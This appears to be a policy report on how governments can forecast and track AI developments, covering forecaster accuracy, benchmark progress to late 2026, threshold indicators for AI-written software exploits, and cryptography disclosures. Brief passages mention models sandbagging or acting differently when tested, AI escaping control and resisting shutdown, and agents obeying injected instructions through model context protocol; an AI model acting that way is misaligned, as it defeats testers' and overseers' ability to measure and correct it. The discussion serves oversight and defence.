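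By the middle of 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
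| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters' median forecast for this had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030.

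On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Bad luck could explain one such result, but four are much harder to explain that way. If the four achievements were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all of them, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They were not independent, since one advance in language models improves performance on all of them. But the chance of all four cannot exceed the chance of the least likely, so the superforecasters' forecasts implied at most a 2.3 percent chance of what happened.

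Their mistake was about AI in particular. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much of green technology. Experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple programs, one that extended the existing trend and one that assumed nothing would change. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend program.

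People who did well on the tournament's 38 near-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than people who did badly, so accuracy on those questions did not show whose views on distant dangers to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. One question still open is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

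Forecasters have since moved their dates. When Grace's team repeated its survey of AI researchers in 2023, respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. It published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates look late beside the record of 2022, but a single profession can delay the date by decades, so a forecaster could say 2050 and still expect AI to surpass most lawyers and accountants long before then. The panel also answered before that autumn's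 results.

In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that 91 percent of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The staff have a financial interest in believing this, but they also see new models before the public does.

### Where things stood in December 2026

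Researchers wrote Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, because AI systems had come close to full marks on older tests such as MMLU. In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues reported in the paper of the same name that even the best systems scored less than 10 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools.

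AI advanced further in mathematics. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the 2026 olympiad, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. Researchers in Grace's 2017 survey had expected it to take about 43 years for AI to routinely prove theorems fit for the best journals.

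AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic also estimated, using its own models as judges, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work.

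More than a billion people use AI, and one early effect contradicts the 2016 forecast about programmers. Undergraduate enrolment in computing at American universities fell by more than 12 percent in the autumn of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Press reports attribute the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, though students may be reacting to the headlines as much as to the job losses.

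### Whether the old pattern holds

Earlier reports usually predicted the direction of change correctly but underestimated its speed. Reports on AI also underestimated the speed of progress on tasks a computer can do with words, symbols or code. The council expected AI to be in most parts of life by 2040, but that took about five years. Forecasters who gave numbers also underestimated the speed, though the specialists among them did so by less than the generalists.

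Official reports tended to expect advances in AI too late, but this pattern does not hold for machines that have to move about in the world. The US National Intelligence Council's slow timetable for robots in 2012 has proved about right, and the chart that ESPAS printed was much too early on driverless cars. Making every forecast date earlier to correct for the pattern would have made the error on cars worse.

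The reports were also less accurate about the direction of change than they first appear. All five expected AI to matter more, but by 2016 so did nearly everyone, so they earn little credit for that. Where they named the workers AI would affect, they mostly named drivers, factory hands, mail sorters and clerks. Programming, writing and mathematics turned out to be easier for machines than driving a lorry through a town. Only the Government Office for Science, in 2016, said plainly that drafting was already within AI's reach and that graduates were exposed, and even it classed programmers as safe.

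Forecasts of large job losses have not yet come true. The council's fictional economist was speaking from about 2028, and ESPAS quoted an estimate of what firms could automate by 2030, up to 30 percent of hours worked worldwide. Employers can take years to reorganise around a system that already does a task. In 2017 and 2021 the council compared AI with the slow spread of electricity, and its caution on this point may still prove better than its critics would now expect.

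## How governments can scan for AI developments

Official reports were right that AI would matter but mostly wrong about how fast it would improve and whose work it would affect first. Another general warning would add little. The record on the earlier shocks suggests six practices that would be more useful.

| Practice | Case that supports it |
|---|---|
| Treat recurring dangers and one-off decisions differently | Reports did well on pandemics and badly on Brexit, which hung on one vote |
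| Print a number and a date | In early 2015, extending the trend in asylum claims would have told ministers more than "new waves" did |
| Ask how people will respond | The National Intelligence Council described a pandemic well in 2012 but no lockdowns |
| Give each warning an owner and money | The Bank of England prepared for a Leave vote, while nobody had to act on Exercise Alice |
| Let officials write about outcomes that ministers dislike | The British government forbade planning for a Leave vote |
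| Keep score | Canadian analysts' records showed that they were too cautious, an error they could correct |

Most of these rest on one or two cases. Keeping score has the best support, because the Canadian study covered more than 1,500 forecasts.

### Four kinds of AI development

Testers can measure some AI capabilities every few months, such as the length of programming task a model can finish. For these, a scanning team can give a dated estimate a year or two ahead, and it should start by assuming that the trend will continue. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple program that extended existing trends. Test scores show what a system can do but not whether hospitals or law firms will use it, which usually takes longer to find out.

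To forecast AI accidents and misuse, a government needs a base rate, which it can get by logging incidents. Suppose it has recorded six serious AI-assisted frauds against public bodies in two years, or three a year. If they occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next six months is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 percent, so a warning that one "may" happen is of little use. The chance of six or more in the next year is only about 8 percent, so a year with six would be a good sign that the rate had risen, and worth reporting to ministers.

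AI forecasts often do not define what would count as a correct prediction. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), William Marcellino predicted that 2026 would bring "a massive cybersecurity incident". Nobody can settle whether he was right, because he did not define "massive", and some attack on a large organisation could be called massive almost every year. He was only answering an interview question, and the explanation that followed was more useful. Many businesses connect their AI agents through a system called model context protocol. Marcellino argued that the agents accept instructions that seem to come from a higher level, so an intruder who fools one server could reach everything below it. A government department can check whether its own agents behave that way.

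Political decisions about AI include export bans, new laws and court rulings. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and no one could have predicted the date by extrapolating trends. A scanning team can list the decisions that are due, who will make them and what each outcome would require of the government. The American warnings about Ukraine suggest that ministers should rely on diplomats and intelligence officers in the last few months before a decision.

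Some developments have no precedent, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control and cannot be shut down. Nobody can give a trustworthy date or probability for these. Officials can still ask what would have to keep working if one happened, and which preparations would be worth making even if it never did. American policymakers and researchers discussed such "no-regrets" actions at a January 2026 meeting about the warning signs of more general and autonomous AI (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2026).

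### One indicator, from vague sentence to score

When a software company releases an update to repair a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, which exposes organisations that have not installed the update. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, gives its members 14 days to install the most serious updates. That deadline is reasonable if attackers need weeks to build an attack, but too long if an AI model that anybody can download needs only a day.

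A foresight report would probably contain a warning such as "AI could increasingly help criminals to exploit weaknesses before organisations can respond." This is almost certainly true, but a department head couldn't tell from it what to do or when.

A question that somebody can settle would read: "On 1 December 2027, will the best AI model that anyone can download write working attacks for at least 20 of 40 recently repaired software flaws, in under 24 hours each?" The team would publish the rule for settling it at the same time:

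- The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, draws the 40 at random from serious flaws that companies repaired in the previous 30 days, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.
- An attack counts if it takes control of a test computer that lacks the update.
- Each attempt may use up to £1,000 of computing.
- Two outside testers check the results. If the institute has not run the test by 31 December, the question is void.

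Suppose, with invented figures, that the best downloadable model managed 4 of the 40 in December 2025 and 12 in December 2026. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it is better to extend the odds than the share. The odds rose about 3.9 times, from 4 against 36 to 12 against 28. Another year at that pace would give odds of about 1.65 to 1, or 62 percent, which is 25 of the 40. Progress at two thirds of that pace would still just reach 20. The forecasters might therefore give "yes" a 75 percent chance, allowing for a slowdown and for chance variation, which can easily move a score out of 40 by three in either direction.

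Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed for RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, finds forecasts of quantities in the middle range more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. So the team should also publish its central estimate, 25, and a range it thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the result, say 16 to 33.

To know when to act, governments need a threshold indicator as well as a probability. This is a measurable sign with a level, fixed in advance, at which an agreed action starts. Here the action is to cut the deadline for serious updates on central government computers from 14 days to three. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber security agency, is responsible for it, and the Treasury agrees beforehand to release £20 million for extra engineers.

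The trigger has to be lower than the danger line of 20 out of 40, because preparation takes time. If departments need three months to hire the engineers and the institute runs the test every three months, up to six months could pass between the model reaching the trigger and the engineers starting work. On the trend above, the model would score about 34 percent six months before it reached 50 percent, so the trigger is 14 out of 40.

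FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that, in American intelligence, the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions. In this case, the head of the cyber agency would dispute the figure of 14 before the first test rather than after an awkward result.

A year later the team can score every part of this except the vague sentence. Suppose the March 2027 test found 15, which set off the trigger. The table gives the scores for two possible results in December.

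| | December result: 27 of 40 | December result: 11 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague sentence | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| 75 percent chance of "yes" | Brier score 0.06 | Brier score 0.56 |
| Range of 16 to 33 | Right | Wrong |
| Trigger at 14 | Engineers in place by June, before the danger line | False alarm |
| Use | Recorded as yes if the deadline changed on time | Recorded as yes, at a cost of £20 million |

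A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but the average over 20 or 30 questions begins to show how accurate the forecasts are. A false alarm is also tolerable if acting on it costs little enough. If the danger has a 75 percent chance of arriving, spending £20 million makes sense when acting early would avoid losses of more than about £27 million.

The result of a real first test could well be above 14, since AI already accounts for most of the surge in recorded software flaws in 2026. If so, the owner would have to act at once.

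### What official bodies already do

The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before and after release, mostly by agreement with the companies. In December 2025 it reported that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. It also estimated that the length of hacking task that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. The worked example needs this kind of series. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models, including Chinese ones.

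Some governments now require incident reports. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The OECD runs a public monitor that finds AI incidents in news coverage, so its count rises with journalists' interest as well as with the number of incidents. Reports to regulators don't depend on news coverage, but the public sees few of them.

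The AI Act also sets a true threshold. If a company uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the company takes on extra duties. Anyone with the training records can check the number, and the consequence follows automatically. But it measures how much computing went into a model, and a company can make a model more capable after training without crossing the threshold. Thresholds for dangerous abilities come mostly from the companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company sets its own level and judges whether its model has reached it.

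Governments have measurements, some incident reports and one legal threshold, but they have seldom linked them. When the British institute published its hacking results, no rule specified which official had to do what if the next figure passed a given level. Governments also seldom publish probabilities that AI developments will happen by a given date, so nobody can tell whether their judgement is improving.

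### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Most secure internet connections depend on public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that exploits the physics of very small particles, could solve them. Although nobody had built one by 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers worldwide that year for replacements based on different mathematics. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

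In December 2026 the warning came from AI companies. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their tests of unreleased models had exposed mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The two companies made their discoveries independently, and the flaws do not affect the NIST standards. The companies told the US government before going public and are withholding their methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December, three days before the announcement, US agencies had said that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat.

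The remedy had already been published. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, told operators to list where they use the old algorithms, deal first with equipment that they cannot update and move to the new standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a rule requiring new national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms was already due to start on 1 January 2027. Eight large technology companies backed the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

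By the test used for the other shocks, the quantum warning partly anticipated these disclosures. It was right about the danger and gave it great weight, but was wrong about the cause. Governments still used it more than any long-range outlook, because replacing the algorithms protects a message whether the attacker has a quantum computer or a clever AI system. British planners also prepared for the wrong cause when they chose influenza, but this helped them less because influenza and a coronavirus call for different measures. Preparing for a consequence works when its possible causes share a remedy, so a scanning team should check that they do before relying on this approach.

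Many AI dangers would pass the check. A hack, a bankruptcy, an export order or a safety recall by the developer could each cut off a government department from an AI system it depends on. In each case the department would need a second supplier and staff who can still do the work by hand.

The cryptography case has weaknesses as evidence, because having standards does not mean that organisations use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the date for moving their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the US government's own deadline from 2035 to 2030. Under a rule from Michele Mosca, a Canadian quantum computing researcher, some secrets are already at risk if the years that data must stay secret plus the years that the move will take exceed the time until somebody can break the old system. An organisation that needs four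 years to switch, and has data that must stay secret for ten, therefore has to start 14 years before the old system can be broken. The NSA said in its advice that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages, and that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

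The new standards were also less safe than they had seemed. In the same week, Anthropic published separate results on the mathematics behind two of them. The company said that the method did not break either standard in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. If a later attack broke them, organisations that had merely swapped one algorithm for another would have to switch again. Otto therefore emphasises "crypto-agility", meaning that an organisation knows where it uses each algorithm and can replace any of them without stopping work.

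### Why keeping score has not caught on

US intelligence agencies have already tried a forecasting system with dates, probabilities and scores. In 2010, the US intelligence director's office and its research agency, IARPA, opened a prediction market on a classified network. Officials bet points on events, and the price of a bet served as the group's estimate of the event's probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) quotes one official's estimate that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then returned it to IARPA, which said that running a finished system was not its job. Funding ran out in 2020.

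Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or a related forecasting tournament. When asked how such projects could become permanent, 15 mentioned bureaucratic politics, 14 mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 12 mentioned ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two said the tools were hard to use, and two said the method was opaque. Some thought managers feared having their mistakes recorded. Others said no office was responsible for making agencies use the tools.

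The percentages are rough. All the interviewees already knew about crowd forecasting, and an answer was counted under a heading if any one researcher thought it fitted. Horowitz and Friedman had also argued for years that agencies should score their forecasts. But the account matches what happened in Britain after Exercise Alice.

One interviewee argued that most big decisions do not depend on whether a chance is 20 or 40 percent. That is often true of a probability on its own, but a threshold indicator partly addresses this because officials have decided beforehand which number would change what they do. Most of those who complained of a lack of interest thought it would be enough for one senior official to ask for the forecasts. Fifteen of the 25 would go further and require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement, although others expected that to become a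 formality.

The claim that the market was more accurate than ordinary reports is disputed. Intelligence reports seldom print probabilities, so the researchers who compared the two had readers infer numbers from the text. *Too soon to tell*, a 2019 commentary, challenged their conclusion. The question remains open because some of the reports' apparent error may have come from the readers. Agencies could settle it by printing numbers, but Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many in American intelligence resist measuring accuracy and prefer to have reviewers criticise reports.

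*Keeping Score* (2021), by Horowitz and colleagues at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that the US government routinely make numerical forecasts and track their accuracy. Its sequel, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), blamed bureaucracy for the failure of earlier American attempts and cited Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for British officials, as evidence that a government can run one.

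RAND has since tried a gentler approach in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which presents forecasting as an addition to methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and "red teams", groups that argue an opponent's case. That could reassure analysts who see a crowd's forecast as a threat to their expertise. It does not address the missing owner, and RAND's own forecasting platform had a similar problem. The platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER in 2022 with seed money from a charitable foundation, and then went to RAND, which has now closed it and keeps the results as an archive. Its 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts, and its organisers scored 298 questions.

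A government that wants AI indicators to last should make an office responsible for them, give that office its own budget, and have a minister or senior official ask for the results on fixed dates.

### Gaming, ageing and surprises

AI companies that know what a test measures can manipulate the result. They could train a model on similar problems to make it look impressive, or hold back its abilities to avoid regulation. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Using new problems makes it harder to train for the test, which is why the worked example draws new flaws each time. Holding back is harder to detect, so it helps to compare test scores with an outside measure, such as how soon after an update real attackers start to exploit the flaw it fixes. If attackers get faster while the test score stays flat, something is wrong with the test.

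Officials can game an indicator too. An owner who would have to find the money to act may ignore an indicator that has passed its set level, as the European Commission did with Greece's asylum system. The tester and the owner should work for different bodies, and an owner who decides not to act should have to publish the reason.

Thresholds also become outdated. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 operations at the end of 2023, when very few models had used that much computing. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Models also went from struggling with school mathematics and multiple-choice exams to nearly solving them within a few years. A threshold tied to a defender's capacity lasts longer. "Half of new flaws in under a day" will matter for as long as departments take longer than a day to install updates. Even so, each threshold should have an expiry date, perhaps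 a year away, so that somebody has to renew or replace it.

The hardest objection to answer is that narrow questions miss surprises. A team with 50 well-built AI indicators in 2021 might have measured image recognition and driverless cars but had nothing on chatbots. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, offers a partial answer. In its method, a team starts from scenarios, identifies the forces behind each one and the signs that would show it was coming, and turns the most informative signs into dated questions. When the answer to a question contradicts a scenario's assumptions, the team rewrites the scenario. This links scenario building and forecasting, which governments usually keep apart, but it still produces no questions about developments that nobody put into a scenario.

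For that reason, the team should reserve some of its time for work that doesn't involve indicators. Each year it could collect and sift ideas about AI with help from the researchers who build the models, as Singapore's analysts have done for public policy. It should also log every important AI development that none of its questions or scenarios covered. The team is measuring the wrong things if this log grows faster than its list of settled questions.
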